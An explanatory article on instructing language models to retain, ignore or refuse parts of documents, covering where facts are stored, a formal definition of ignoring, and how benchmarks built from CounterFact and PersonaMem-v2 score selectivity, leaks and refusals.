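# Telling a language model what to remember, what to ignore and what to refuse: methods and tests

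## Where a model can hold a fact, and what it means to retain, ignore or refuse one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Most of what it can state about the world comes from the very large body of text it was trained on. People who deploy these models usually want them to take in more information afterwards, such as a company's handbook, the minutes of a meeting or something a user mentioned last week. A learning instruction is a plain-language statement of what the model should keep, ignore or refuse from a given document or conversation.

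*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) motivates the idea with the example of a medical practice that wants an AI agent to support patients after surgery. The doctors want the agent to learn from years of call transcripts when nurses handle a patient's question alone and when they escalate it to a doctor. They don't want it to learn the drug doses mentioned in the calls, because some are out of date. The current doses are in protocol documents, from which the agent should learn the facts but not the technical tone.

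Whether a model can follow such an instruction depends a good deal on where the information ends up.

### Four places a fact can sit

Weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them. They change during training but not during ordinary use. To put a new fact there, a developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples that contain the fact. This adjusts the weights until the model produces the fact. Fine-tuning is expensive, and when developers do it repeatedly the model tends to lose older knowledge, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. It is also hard to find where in the weights a given fact is stored. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, rates memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and memory outside it as the strongest.

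The prompt is all the text a model is given when it answers, including the question and any documents, instructions and earlier conversation that the surrounding software has added. A model can use a fact from its prompt immediately, without training, which researchers call in-context learning. It can no longer use that fact once the prompt is removed. In a standard model, computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, and answers tend to get worse as the prompt gets longer.

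A text memory is a store of written notes or past messages outside the model. *NextMem* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The model extracts a note from what it has just read and saves it. When a question comes later, the model writes a search query, a retrieval program fetches the matching notes, and the model answers with those notes in its prompt. The same arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation when the store holds documents rather than notes. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) tested the open-source system Mem0, whose store grew from 76 memories after 64 events to 386 after 256. Each search returned the ten memories most similar to the question, about 300 tokens (word pieces) in all. A fact in a text memory influences an answer only through the prompt, so any weakness in how models treat their prompts also affects how they use the memory.

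Neural memory is a store of vectors separate from the model's weights. The system updates it from new text, and it influences later answers. Each vector is a list of numbers like those the network computes internally as it reads. In MemoryLLM, a system built on the open Llama-3 model, the network reads a document once, and the system saves the last 256 vectors at each layer into a memory pool. When a question comes, the system places some of the saved vectors in front of the network's own at every layer. Nobody can read such a memory as text. The pool has a fixed size, so new vectors overwrite old ones at random. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel's own system, generalized neural memory (GNM), starts from MemoryLLM and adds the learning instruction to what the network reads while writing to memory.

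The borders between these places are partly conventional. Han and colleagues classify weights, add-on modules and internal vectors together as "parametric memory", while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) puts internal vectors in a separate class, "latent memory". Titans, another neural memory, stores new information by changing the weights of a small memory module during use, which looks a lot like fine-tuning. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, sensibly settle such cases by asking whether engineers designed the component to operate as memory, with its own rules for reading and writing, and whether it changes during use or only in training. Titans counts as a memory by that test, even though its contents are weights.

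### Write time and read time

Write time is the moment information enters a memory, and read time is the moment the model uses that memory to answer a question. An instruction can take effect at either time.

With a bare prompt, the software only appends the document and the instruction, so the model has to do all the selecting when it answers, with the unwanted text still in the prompt. With fine-tuning, any selection must happen before or during the training run. With a text memory, the system can either decline to store a note or store everything and filter what it retrieves. With a neural memory, the main opportunity to select comes when the network writes the document to memory by compressing it into vectors.

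Filtering at write time means choosing what to keep before the question is known, and whatever the system drops is lost. Waiting until read time lets the system use the question to choose, but it requires keeping the whole archive, including the parts that nobody should use. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* compared the two on logs of changing access permissions, where an answer depends on a handful of earlier lines. One memory kept only the lines that bear on the current state, without seeing the question. Another kept everything and picked out the relevant lines once the question was known. The second did as well as the first, but it needed the full archive and a hand-written rule about which lines depend on which.

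*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a result that slightly favours filtering at write time. With a polluted store and no filtering, a model answered 12.5 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy was 93.8 percent when a strong model screened the retrieved passages at read time, and 100 percent when the system screened facts before storing them. Using both screens gave 93.8 percent, because the read-time screen sometimes rejected a correct fact. The gap between 93.8 and 100 is only about one standard deviation, so the experiment is much better evidence that filtering helps than that filtering early is better. The experiment also dealt with bad information, whereas the harder problem with learning instructions is that the model should sometimes leave alone a fact that is true and relevant.

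### The three behaviours

A model retains a fact if it answers questions about that fact as the document does, even when the document contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given.

To ignore part of a document is to answer as if that part had never been in it. This can be made exact. Let $M$ be the contents of the memory before a document $D$ arrives with an instruction $I$, and let $U$ be whatever procedure takes the document in, so that the memory afterwards is $U(M, I, D)$. Bennett and colleagues use this notation for vectors, but $M$ could equally be the text of a prompt, a folder of notes or the weights. Call $X$ the part of the document to ignore, and $D \setminus X$ the same document with that part cut out. Write $p(y \mid q, M)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $q$ when its memory is $M$. Then the model ignores $X$ if, for every question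 $q$ and every answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid q,\ U(M, I, D)) \;=\; p(y \mid q,\ U(M, I, D \setminus X)).$$

A model ignores part of a document if it answers as it would have without that part, even when that answer is wrong. Its whole probability distribution over answers must stay the same, so this standard is stricter than a ban on repeating the ignored text. Suppose a model would normally call a politician a mayor, and the ignored sentence describes him as a bishop. If the model now calls him a governor, it hasn't repeated the sentence, but something in the document has still changed its answer. The standard applies to every question, including indirect ones and ones in other languages.

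No real system will meet this exactly, so in practice we allow a small distance between the two sides. A stronger requirement is that the two memories themselves be identical, $U(M, I, D) = U(M, I, D \setminus X)$. A text memory can meet this requirement by storing a note that leaves out the ignored sentence, but a prompt that contains the whole document cannot, however well the model behaves.

To refuse a fact is to decline to answer questions about it while answering others normally. In Bennett and colleagues' tests, the required reply is the single word "Sorry". Unlike ignoring, refusing requires the model to recognise the fact when someone asks about it, so the model must keep some trace of it, though not necessarily the answer. For one of their comparison systems, which stores written notes, the researchers had the model end a note with a policy line that names the subjects to refuse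 but omits what the document claimed about them. A user who hears "Sorry" can guess that there is something to hide, whereas a model that properly ignores a fact gives no sign in its answers that the fact was ever there.

### One document, three instructions

Bennett and colleagues test these behaviours with counterfactual facts, deliberately false statements such as "Angola is in Antarctica". The falsehood is useful because a model that answers "Antarctica" must have got it from the document. Take three statements of this kind and wrap them in JSON, a notation that puts text in labelled braces:

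`{'reply': 'Jesper Olsen plays as quarterback. Raymond Laborde holds the title of bishop. Angola is in Antarctica.'}`

In reality, Olsen was a midfielder, Laborde was a mayor and Angola is in Africa. We assume the model would give those answers unaided. For each of three instructions, the table shows the correct replies to questions about these facts and to a fourth question about a country that the document never mentions.

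| Question | No document | Learn only the sports facts | Learn only the format | Learn all the facts, but refuse questions about the continent fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What position does Olsen play? | midfielder | quarterback | `{'reply': 'midfielder'}` | quarterback |
| What title does Laborde hold? | mayor | mayor | `{'reply': 'mayor'}` | bishop |
| Which continent is Angola in? | Africa | Africa | `{'reply': 'Africa'}` | Sorry |
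| Which continent is Kenya in? | Africa | Africa | `{'reply': 'Africa'}` | Africa |

Under the sports instruction, "bishop" would be a leak, meaning an answer that uses information the model was supposed to ignore. "Sorry" would also be wrong, because a model that had never seen the sentence would have no reason to decline. The format instruction shows that what a model should keep need not be a fact. In that case, $X$ is all three statements, and $D \setminus X$ is an empty pair of braces with a label. The Kenya row tests whether the effects spread too far. Learning something odd about Angola should not change the model's answers about other African countries, and refusing to discuss Angola should not stop it from discussing them.

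The same document appears under every instruction, so a system needs both the document and the instruction to fill in the table.

### What ignoring is not

Ignoring a statement is easy to confuse with disbelieving it. Suppose a transcript contains the sentence "the patient takes aspirin", and the model has no other information about her medicines. A model that disbelieves the sentence will answer that she does not take aspirin, while a model that ignores it will remain as unsure as it was before. Disbelief violates the equality because the model's answer still depends on the document.

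Deletion concerns information that has already had an effect. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean removing some training data so that the model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without it. They complain that researchers now also use the term for refusal, for overwriting one fact with another and for merely making an answer less likely. Their standard, like the ignoring condition, compares what happened with what would have happened if the data had never arrived. But an instruction to ignore comes with the document, so the system has a chance never to take the information in, whereas deletion, which a user might request later, has to undo the information's effect.

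A model can also stop using information that it still holds. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) questioned models that had supposedly forgotten something and found that the forgetting held much better in some languages and scripts than in others, which a test in English alone would have missed. It may well be enough for a model not to use the clinic's old doses, but a patient's private details probably require the stronger condition, which applies to the memory itself.

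Finally, catastrophic forgetting is the accidental loss of old knowledge, whereas ignoring is deliberate and applies to new text. But a memory that has lost everything meets the ignoring condition perfectly, so meeting it means little unless the same memory also retains what it should.

Psychologists have studied a human version of this task, called directed forgetting. *Pupil Fluctuations Signal Intentional Forgetting of Natural Scenes* describes the item method, in which a cue to remember or forget follows each item, and the experimenter then tells people to disregard the cues and tests them on everything. *Can People Intentionally and Selectively Forget Prose Material?* explains the list method, in which the cue to forget comes after a whole list. People remember less of what they have tried to forget. Jarrett (2009), in *Can we deliberately forget specific parts of what we’ve read?*,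 reports the closest parallel to a learning instruction, an experiment by Peter Delaney and colleagues. Students memorised sentences about two imaginary men, Tom and Alex, and the experimenters then told half of them to forget the sentences about Tom. Those students later recalled 28 percent of the Tom sentences, compared with 39 percent for students without the cue. When the sentences about each man formed a theme, the effect disappeared, possibly because remembering one sentence brought back the others.

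This is a poor performance by the standard of the equality. Students who had never read about Tom would have recalled almost nothing, and 28 percent is much closer to 39 than to zero. Psychologists measure directed forgetting against people who tried to remember, whereas the definition of ignoring uses a reader who never saw the text as the baseline. The human effect is not deletion either. *Temporarily Unavailable* (Tempel, Niederée and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that suppressed memories often come back. Language models with a similar cue in the prompt do no better. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a stream in which 46 labels kept changing their values, with an instruction near the end to forget all earlier values of a label. At 100 changes per label, the instruction improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the errors clustered around values that appeared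 just before the instruction.

### Hard cases

If a document contains a fact the model already knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, a model told to ignore that fact should still answer "Paris", because it would have done so anyway. A tester can't use this question to tell whether the model ignored the document or leaked it, since the answer is the same either way. Bennett and colleagues discarded 39.4 percent of the evaluations in their test on user preferences because a trained model with nothing in memory already picked the answer that matched the preference. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about training data, that removing an example's influence removes only the additional knowledge that came from that example. By contrast, a model told to refuse questions about the French capital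 must withhold "Paris" even though it knew the answer before it saw the document.

Facts that can be inferred from others are harder to handle. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family in which Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. By the paper's rule, which overlooks stepchildren, Wyatt is therefore Camila's child. Suppose a document states all three facts, with an instruction to ignore only the third. A model that retains the other two may still infer the third. This isn't a leak by the definition, because a reader of the document without that sentence could have inferred it too.

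Preventing the model from reaching the conclusion at all is a stricter requirement. For deletion, Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning: the target must not be deducible from the facts that remain. The system therefore has to give up a supporting fact, either the husband or the father, and the request doesn't specify which. For more than half of the facts in their invented families, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough. When they tried four unlearning methods on four models, the methods either left the target deducible or removed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. Whoever writes an instruction should therefore state whether it applies to the sentence or the conclusion. This matters for the clinic because the model may be able to work out an outdated dose from the number of tablets and the strength of each.

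A fact may also fit two categories. Laborde's title of bishop is an occupation, and it is arguably also a fact about religion. The equality cannot settle whether a model told to learn the religious facts and ignore the occupations should learn his title, because it takes $X$ as given and the dispute is about what $X$ contains. Bennett and colleagues avoid the problem in the way they build their data. A language model sorted each statement into one of 16 categories, the researchers dropped 404 statements that fitted none, and each document draws its facts from different categories. But a sentence in real text, such as "She came out in a rash after the penicillin, so I fetched the doctor", can be about both escalation and medication. The harm each mistake would do seems the best guide here. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a medical agent must not miss a drug allergy,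 while a casual chat assistant can miss a good deal without serious harm. An instruction that excludes doses, rather than everything about medication, would not exclude the penicillin sentence.

In the last case, two documents both state that Angola is in Antarctica, and the model is told to ignore the statement in one and learn it from the other. These instructions are compatible. Without the ignored statement, the other document still supplies "Antarctica", so that is the correct answer, whichever document came first. An instruction to ignore a statement in one source applies only to that source, and a person who wants the model to disregard the fact everywhere has to ask for that. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same distinction for training data, between undoing the effect of particular examples ("untraining") and removing everything of that kind that the model learned from any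 source ("unlearning").

An instruction to refuse can create a real conflict. If one document comes with an order to refuse questions about Angola and the other with an order to learn the fact, comparing against the case where a document is missing cannot settle what the model should do, because both orders are about the reply itself. The system needs a rule for which order takes precedence. It could follow the latest instruction, the most cautious one, or the one from the person with more authority, but each of these rules will sometimes give the wrong result. Bennett and colleagues leave conflicting instructions to future work.

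## How selectivity is measured

The condition for ignoring covers every possible question, so a test uses a sample of some hundreds or thousands and counts the answers. Bennett and colleagues want such a test to present a sequence of documents, each with its own learning instruction, because a memory that works for one document may fail once others arrive. After each document, the test should include questions about both what the model had to learn and what it had to ignore, because a model that stores everything would look perfect if tested only on learned content.

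A model should also be unable to pass the test by reading the documents alone. If every document in a dataset came with an instruction to ignore sports facts, a model could learn to skip sports without using the instruction. Bennett and colleagues therefore assign instructions to documents at random, so the model is sometimes told to learn a sentence about a football position, sometimes to ignore it and sometimes to refuse it. They knew of no dataset that met these requirements, so they built two from existing material, one about false facts and one about users' preferences.

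### The fact benchmark

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the CounterFact dataset in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test model editing, which means changing a model's weights to alter a single fact. Each of the dataset's 21,919 records contains a true statement, a false replacement for the answer, some rewordings, and "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true answer. The earlier question about Kenya is a neighbourhood prompt. The researchers chose false answers to which a model initially assigns a low probability, because earlier tests had often used answers that were already likely, which made editing look easier than it is.

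Neighbourhood prompts reveal damage that other questions don't. An older test, zsRE, checks each edit against one unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues ran seven editing methods on GPT-2 XL, and all scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent on those unrelated facts. The unedited model scored 24.2, so none of the methods seemed to do any harm. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited model scored 78.1 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered that to 40.4. Fine-tuning a larger model, GPT-J, inserted every false fact, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of the neighbourhood prompts wrong.

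Bennett and colleagues kept 21,514 of the facts, sorted into four groups (languages, locations, occupations and organisations) of four categories each. They withheld the smallest category in each group from training: northern and central European languages; continents; religion; and occupations in science, academia, law and medicine. In the test, every instruction to learn or refuse facts names one of these four categories, so the model has never trained on an instruction about that topic. The rest of the wording is familiar, though. For example, the instruction to memorise only facts about continents is nearly the same as the training instruction about countries. The test therefore shows whether a model can handle a new topic, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

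A program makes each document by picking a number from 3 to 8, choosing that many categories, and listing one fact from each in bullets. A few test documents have only two facts because the program keeps making documents until it runs short of facts. Since each category in a document has only one fact, an instruction to learn a category always applies to a single line. The main test has 216 episodes of ten documents each.

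The benchmark also tests whether a model can learn a format without learning the facts. Bennett and colleagues made 60 formats by combining five notations, such as JSON and XML, with twelve labels each, such as "reply" or "answer". Of the 48 formats that don't use XML, 40 are used for training and eight to help decide when to stop training. The test uses only the twelve XML formats, so a model that has only memorised the training formats will fail. Once instructed to adopt a format, the model should use it for the rest of the episode, even when the right reply is "Sorry".

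### The preference benchmark

The other benchmark adapts *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 1,000 invented users and their preferences. Each preference comes with a question whose best answer depends on it, a reply that takes it into account, and three sensible replies that ignore or contradict it. Bennett and colleagues had a language model rewrite the preferences as first-person sentences, such as "I prefer Sony cameras and Sony-compatible accessories." They then joined two to five of one user's preferences, each on a different topic, into a short chat in which an assistant asks the user to introduce themselves. The instruction names one topic to remember. In the test, that topic is one of ten that never appeared in training: sports, music, travel, fashion, technology, photography, gardening, education, science or pets. The test has 400 conversations, grouped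 into 40 episodes of ten, with 1,481 questions in total.

Bennett and colleagues put an example question in the prompt of one comparison system. A user mentions liking strong dark roast coffee with oat milk and cooking a lot of Thai food. Later the user asks what to order at a new coffee shop, and the model must choose among a fruity pour-over, a dark-roast latte with oat milk, a matcha latte and an iced caramel macchiato. If the instruction was to remember coffee preferences, the dark-roast latte is correct. If the instruction was to remember only cooking preferences, the model should recommend whatever it would have recommended to a stranger.

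The test has to record each model's no-memory answer, which is the answer the model gives when its memory and prompt contain no document. The test needs this record because no reference source lists what a model would recommend to a stranger.

### Scores for facts, formats and refusals

For the fact benchmark, write $a(q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$, $o_q$ for the original, true answer and $o^*_q$ for the false answer in the document. Let $L$ be the questions about facts to learn, $G$ the questions about facts to ignore, and $N$ the neighbourhood questions for the facts to learn. Then

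$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{|\{q \in L : a(q) = o^*_q\}|}{|L|}$$

$$\text{Selectivity} = \frac{|\{q \in G : a(q) = o_q\}|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|\{q \in N : a(q) = o_q\}|}{|N|}.$$

In a neighbourhood question, $o_q$ is the answer that the neighbour shares with the edited fact, such as "Africa" for Kenya. Selectivity and specificity are both higher when the model gives the original answer. Selectivity falls when the model uses a sentence it was told to ignore, while specificity falls when the model takes a sentence it was told to learn and applies it to the wrong subject.

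Format accuracy is the share of replies that use the required format, out of those that should. Format selectivity is the share of replies that do not use the document's format, out of those where the model was not told to. A system that never changes its format scores 0 on format accuracy and 100 on format selectivity, so a format selectivity score means little without the format accuracy score.

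For refusals, let $S$ be the questions that the model should refuse and $R$ the questions to which it replies "Sorry". Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}.$$

Precision falls when a model refuses too much, and recall falls when it answers questions it should have refused. The original MemoryLLM almost never refused but happened to be right when it did, so its precision is 100 percent, while its recall and $F_1$ are both below 1 percent.

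### What counts as the original answer

The formulas don't specify how the tester determines $a(q)$. CounterFact's own scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, without having the model write one. In an example from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The tester gives the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and checks whether "Rome" now has a higher probability than "Paris". For a neighbour such as the Louvre, "Paris" should still have the higher probability. This comparison remains the standard protocol, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses it unchanged.

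Bennett and colleagues score facts from the probabilities for the first token of the answer, skipping any format tag before it. Their results suggest that they too compare only the true answer with the false one. If a model treats facts to learn and facts to ignore alike, whatever its instructions, its accuracy and selectivity should add up to about 100 under this scoring. The original MemoryLLM scored 81.8 and 19.2, a total of 101.0, and Llama-3 with the documents in its prompt scored 76.4 and 22.0, a total of 98.4. If a third answer could count as wrong on both kinds of question, the totals would probably be much lower.

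On this reading, a model that ignores a document perfectly can still score below 100 on selectivity. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL already ranked the false answer above the true one in 22.2 percent of CounterFact cases, and GPT-J did so in 16.3 percent. If GPT-J ignored every document perfectly, its selectivity would therefore be about 84. Newer models have more factual knowledge, so their maximum score is likely higher, but selectivity still measures general knowledge as well as the ability to ignore. Specificity has the same weakness, because a model that could never locate Kenya will lose points however it handles the sentence about Angola.

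The comparison can also miss a failure. If a model should have ignored Laborde's title of bishop but now calls him a governor, it still gets full marks as long as "mayor" remains more probable than "bishop".

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* also uses a stricter neighbourhood test that puts the edited statement directly before the question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A model that tends to repeat a recent word will fail this test. A system that keeps its documents in the prompt routinely faces this condition, because the false statement is always somewhere before the question.

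### Why the scores are combined with a harmonic mean

Bennett and colleagues sum up the three fact scores with their harmonic mean, as Meng and colleagues did for the scores in CounterFact. The reason is easiest to see from a lopsided result. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, read the documents and instructions in its prompt and scored 97.4 on accuracy, 2.7 on selectivity and 62.2 on specificity. The ordinary average is

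$$\frac{97.4 + 2.7 + 62.2}{3} = 54.1,$$

which looks like a mediocre but usable system. The harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{97.4} + \frac{1}{2.7} + \frac{1}{62.2}} = \frac{3}{0.0103 + 0.3704 + 0.0161} \approx 7.6.$$

A harmonic mean of three scores can never exceed three times the lowest, so a selectivity of 2.7 limits the total to at most 8.1, whatever the other two scores are. This limit is appropriate because a model that learns everything it reads has not followed the instruction. With an ordinary average, a model that learned nothing could score 67 by getting 0 for accuracy and 100 for both selectivity and specificity.

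The drawback is that the combined score depends heavily on the lowest of the three scores and barely changes with the others. If Qwen's selectivity doubled to 5.4, which would still be very poor, its combined score would rise from 7.6 to 14.2. If its specificity rose from 62.2 to 100, the combined score would rise only to 7.7. Comparing the separate scores is therefore safer than comparing two low combined scores. The harmonic mean is also undefined when a score is zero, and most of the systems scored zero on format accuracy, which Bennett and colleagues leave out of the main score. Finally, the harmonic mean gives the three scores equal weight, although some of the errors behind them may do much more harm than others.

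### Leaks and other changes of answer

On the preference benchmark, the model's choice is the letter from A to D with the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions about the topic to learn on which it picks the reply that fits the preference. For questions about the other topics, let $t$ be the option that fits the ignored preference, $b$ the model's no-memory answer and $a$ its answer after reading the conversation. Three measures describe what happened:

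$$\text{Leak} = P(a = t)$$

$$\text{Preserved} = P(a = b)$$

$$P(\text{Leak} \mid \text{Deviation}) = P(a = t \mid a \neq b).$$

The last measure is the share of changed answers that land on the ignored preference. A model that changes its answer has three other options, so random changes would land on the preference a third of the time. A much higher share means that the ignored text is shifting answers towards the preference. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus Leak.

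These measures only make sense if the model's answer with nothing in memory differs from the option that fits the preference. Suppose a model with nothing in memory would recommend the dark-roast latte with oat milk to anyone. If it was supposed to learn the coffee preference, it scores a point even if it learned nothing. If it was supposed to ignore the preference, the test counts a leak even if it ignored it completely. Bennett and colleagues call such a match a collision. They remove every question on which either of their two trained systems, GNM and the fine-tuned in-context model, with nothing in memory, picks the option that fits the preference. The in-context model is trained on the same document-instruction pairs as GNM but reads all the documents and instructions in its prompt.

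The test repeats questions after later documents, so the 1,481 questions produce 8,188 evaluations. The filter removes 3,225 of these (39.4 percent), leaving 4,963. The headline results come from the 892 remaining evaluations that concern the conversation the model has just read.

Filtering also ties the three measures together. Every answer either matches the no-memory answer or deviates from it, so

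$$P(a = t) = P(a = b)\,P(a = t \mid a = b) + P(a \neq b)\,P(a = t \mid a \neq b).$$

After filtering, $b$ is never equal to $t$. A model that keeps its no-memory answer therefore cannot be leaking, and the first product on the right is zero. This leaves

$$\text{Leak} = (1 - \text{Preserved}) \times P(\text{Leak} \mid \text{Deviation}).$$

If a model is asked 200 questions about ignored preferences and keeps its no-memory answer on 160 of them, Preserved is 80 percent. If 10 of the 40 changed answers match the ignored preference, the share of deviations that leak is 25 percent, and Leak is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 5$ percent. If another model also changes 40 answers but 30 of them match the preference, its Leak is 15 percent, because its changes mostly follow the text it was told to ignore. Similarly, GNM and the fine-tuned in-context model have nearly equal figures for Preserved but very different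 shares of leaking deviations.

The equation is exact only for the two systems whose no-memory answers define the filter. The original MemoryLLM kept its no-memory answer on 67.0 percent of the questions about ignored preferences, and 47.9 percent of its deviations were leaks, so the equation gives a Leak of 15.8 percent, but the reported figure is 20.9 percent. The other 5.1 points come from questions on which MemoryLLM picked the preferred option both with and without the conversation. About a quarter of its reported leaks are therefore not evidence that the conversation changed its answer.

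### How much the filter changes

Removing two fifths of the evaluations could easily decide which system wins, so Bennett and colleagues recalculated the results with four different filters.

| Filter | GNM score | Fine-tuned in-context score | GNM Leak | Fine-tuned in-context Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.6 | 77.1 | 24.8 | 34.4 |
| Each model's own no-memory answer | 92.9 | 89.5 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
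| Either trained model's no-memory answer (main results) | 93.8 | 90.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| No-memory answer of any of four models | 94.6 | 91.8 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Removing the filter raises Leak from 6.1 to 24.8 percent for GNM and from 10.5 to 34.4 percent for the fine-tuned in-context model. Accuracy, calculated from the scores, changes little, rising from 93.6 to about 94 percent for GNM and from 91.5 to about 94 percent for the in-context model. Most of the additional leaks are probably collisions in which the model kept its usual answer, so the filtered figures better estimate how often ignored text affects an answer. GNM leads under every filter, so the choice of filter is unlikely to explain its lead.

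The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on which models supply the no-memory answers. A Leak of 6.1 percent here therefore can't be compared with a figure from a test that filters questions differently. The results also don't cover the questions that the filter removes.

The share of deviations that leak is also calculated from a small number of answers. Each conversation has one preference to learn, so roughly 650 of the 892 headline questions must concern ignored ones. GNM changed its answer on 18.6 percent of these, or about 120, so its share of 32.8 percent could easily be off by eight points. Over six training runs the share averaged 27.2 percent, below the one third expected by chance. The wrong options may be more attractive on these questions than the option that matches the ignored preference, or GNM may have learned to steer slightly away from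 what it was told to ignore, which, like disbelief, would still be a failure to ignore it.

Preserved comes closer to the definition of ignoring than selectivity does, because it compares a model's answers with its own answers under another condition rather than with the correct ones. But Preserved uses the model's answers with an empty memory as the baseline, whereas the definition uses its answers with a memory of the same document minus the ignored part. The difference matters when a preference the model may remember is relevant to a question about one it must ignore. Suppose a model may remember that a user travels constantly but must ignore that she likes hosting dinners. If she asks how to spend a free weekend, her travelling could properly change the recommendation, but the test would count this as a failure to preserve the answer. A cleaner test would also give the model a copy of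 the conversation without the ignored sentence and compare the two answers. Some tests of text memories already use paired control dialogues like this.

### What the benchmarks leave out

False facts make it clear where an answer came from, but they are an odd thing to ask a model to ignore. A model already has strong reasons to say that Angola is in Africa, whereas the clinic's outdated doses are plausible and the model may have no firm answer of its own. Private details differ even more, because the model could not answer at all without the document. *PersonaMem-v2* does include such details, but Bennett and colleagues removed 1,854 sensitive entries, such as passport numbers, because they didn't fit a chat in which users introduce themselves. They also removed 4,665 requests to forget something, since their test concerns what a model stores. These choices were sensible for a controlled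 experiment, but they exclude the material that people would most want a model not to store.

In the adapted version, the preferences are also easier to recognise because the user states each one outright. Jiang and colleagues built the original dataset around implicit preferences, which a model has to infer from what a user says and does, and they found that leading models struggled with this.

Because both benchmarks score short answers, they would also miss a model that picks the right first token but brings up the ignored fact two sentences later. Meng and colleagues found a similar problem in model editing. Their method did best on the automatic scores, but 15 volunteers who read longer passages found its text somewhat less fluent than a rival method's, which the automatic scores had missed. Multiple choice may instead make a model seem worse at ignoring information, since it lists the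 ignored preference as one of four options. A model that would never mention oat milk in an open conversation may pick it from a list.

The neat categories are probably the biggest simplification. Each instruction in the fact benchmark names the kind of fact to learn and the kinds to exclude, and each document contains only one fact of the kind to learn. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a model can tell apart two facts in the same category. A clinic, for example, might want the model to learn the current dose and ignore the old one, though both are facts about medication.

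The preferences are harder to label because some fit more than one topic. "I attend folk-music festivals to stay connected to my heritage" is labelled culture, and "I've felt emotionally drained from constant travel and public speaking" is labelled work. A model told to remember only music preferences could reasonably keep the first, and one told to remember only travel preferences could keep the second, but the test would count answers based on either as leaks. Some of the measured leaks may therefore be disagreements about what the instruction covers. Bennett and colleagues expand each topic into a short description, which should make such cases rarer but not eliminate them.

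*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a successor to the preference dataset, tests some of what these questions cannot. It includes preferences that change over time, answers that overuse what the system knows about a user, and situations where using a remembered detail would be socially inappropriate. The strongest agents solved only slightly more than half of the benchmark.

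## Telling an untrained model to disregard text in its prompt

The simplest way to use a learning instruction is to put it in the prompt after the document and rely on the model to follow it. Bennett and colleagues tried this on their fact benchmark, without any extra training, with three open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B (8B means 8 billion weights). Each document in the prompt was followed directly by its own instruction. The scores below are for questions about the newest document, whose instruction was also closest to the question.

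To help the models, the prompt included an explanation of the layout and a worked example before the test documents. In the example, the model should learn only which instruments people play, and the instruction was to answer questions about the other facts as though it had never seen the document. The model should therefore answer that Nigel Butterley plays the violin, but that Olsen is still a midfielder and Laborde still a mayor.

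| System | Accuracy | Selectivity | 100 − selectivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, all documents in the prompt | 76.4 | 22.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, all documents in the prompt | 97.4 | 2.7 | 97.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, all documents in the prompt | 98.5 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama3-8B with retrieval | 73.2 | 29.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama3-8B with HippoRAG | 84.3 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 73.3 |
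| Qwen3-14B with retrieval | 81.5 | 19.0 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemma3-12B with retrieval | 81.4 | 22.6 | 77.4 | 44.8 |

The totals suggest that the scoring compares only the true answer with the false one. If so, 100 minus selectivity is the percentage of facts to ignore for which the model still gave the document's answer. An instruction that worked would push this percentage far below accuracy. With all the documents in the prompt, the two figures always differ by less than two points, so the models probably answered much as they would have without the instructions. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave the document's answer for 97.4 percent of the facts to learn and 97.3 percent of the facts to ignore.

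Bennett and colleagues point out that the two larger, newer models, Qwen and Gemma, have even worse selectivity scores than Llama3-8B, but Llama was no better at choosing what to ignore. It stuck to the true answer more often for every kind of fact, including the facts it was supposed to learn. Qwen and Gemma follow the text in their prompts more closely, which is usually what a developer wants when putting documents in a prompt.

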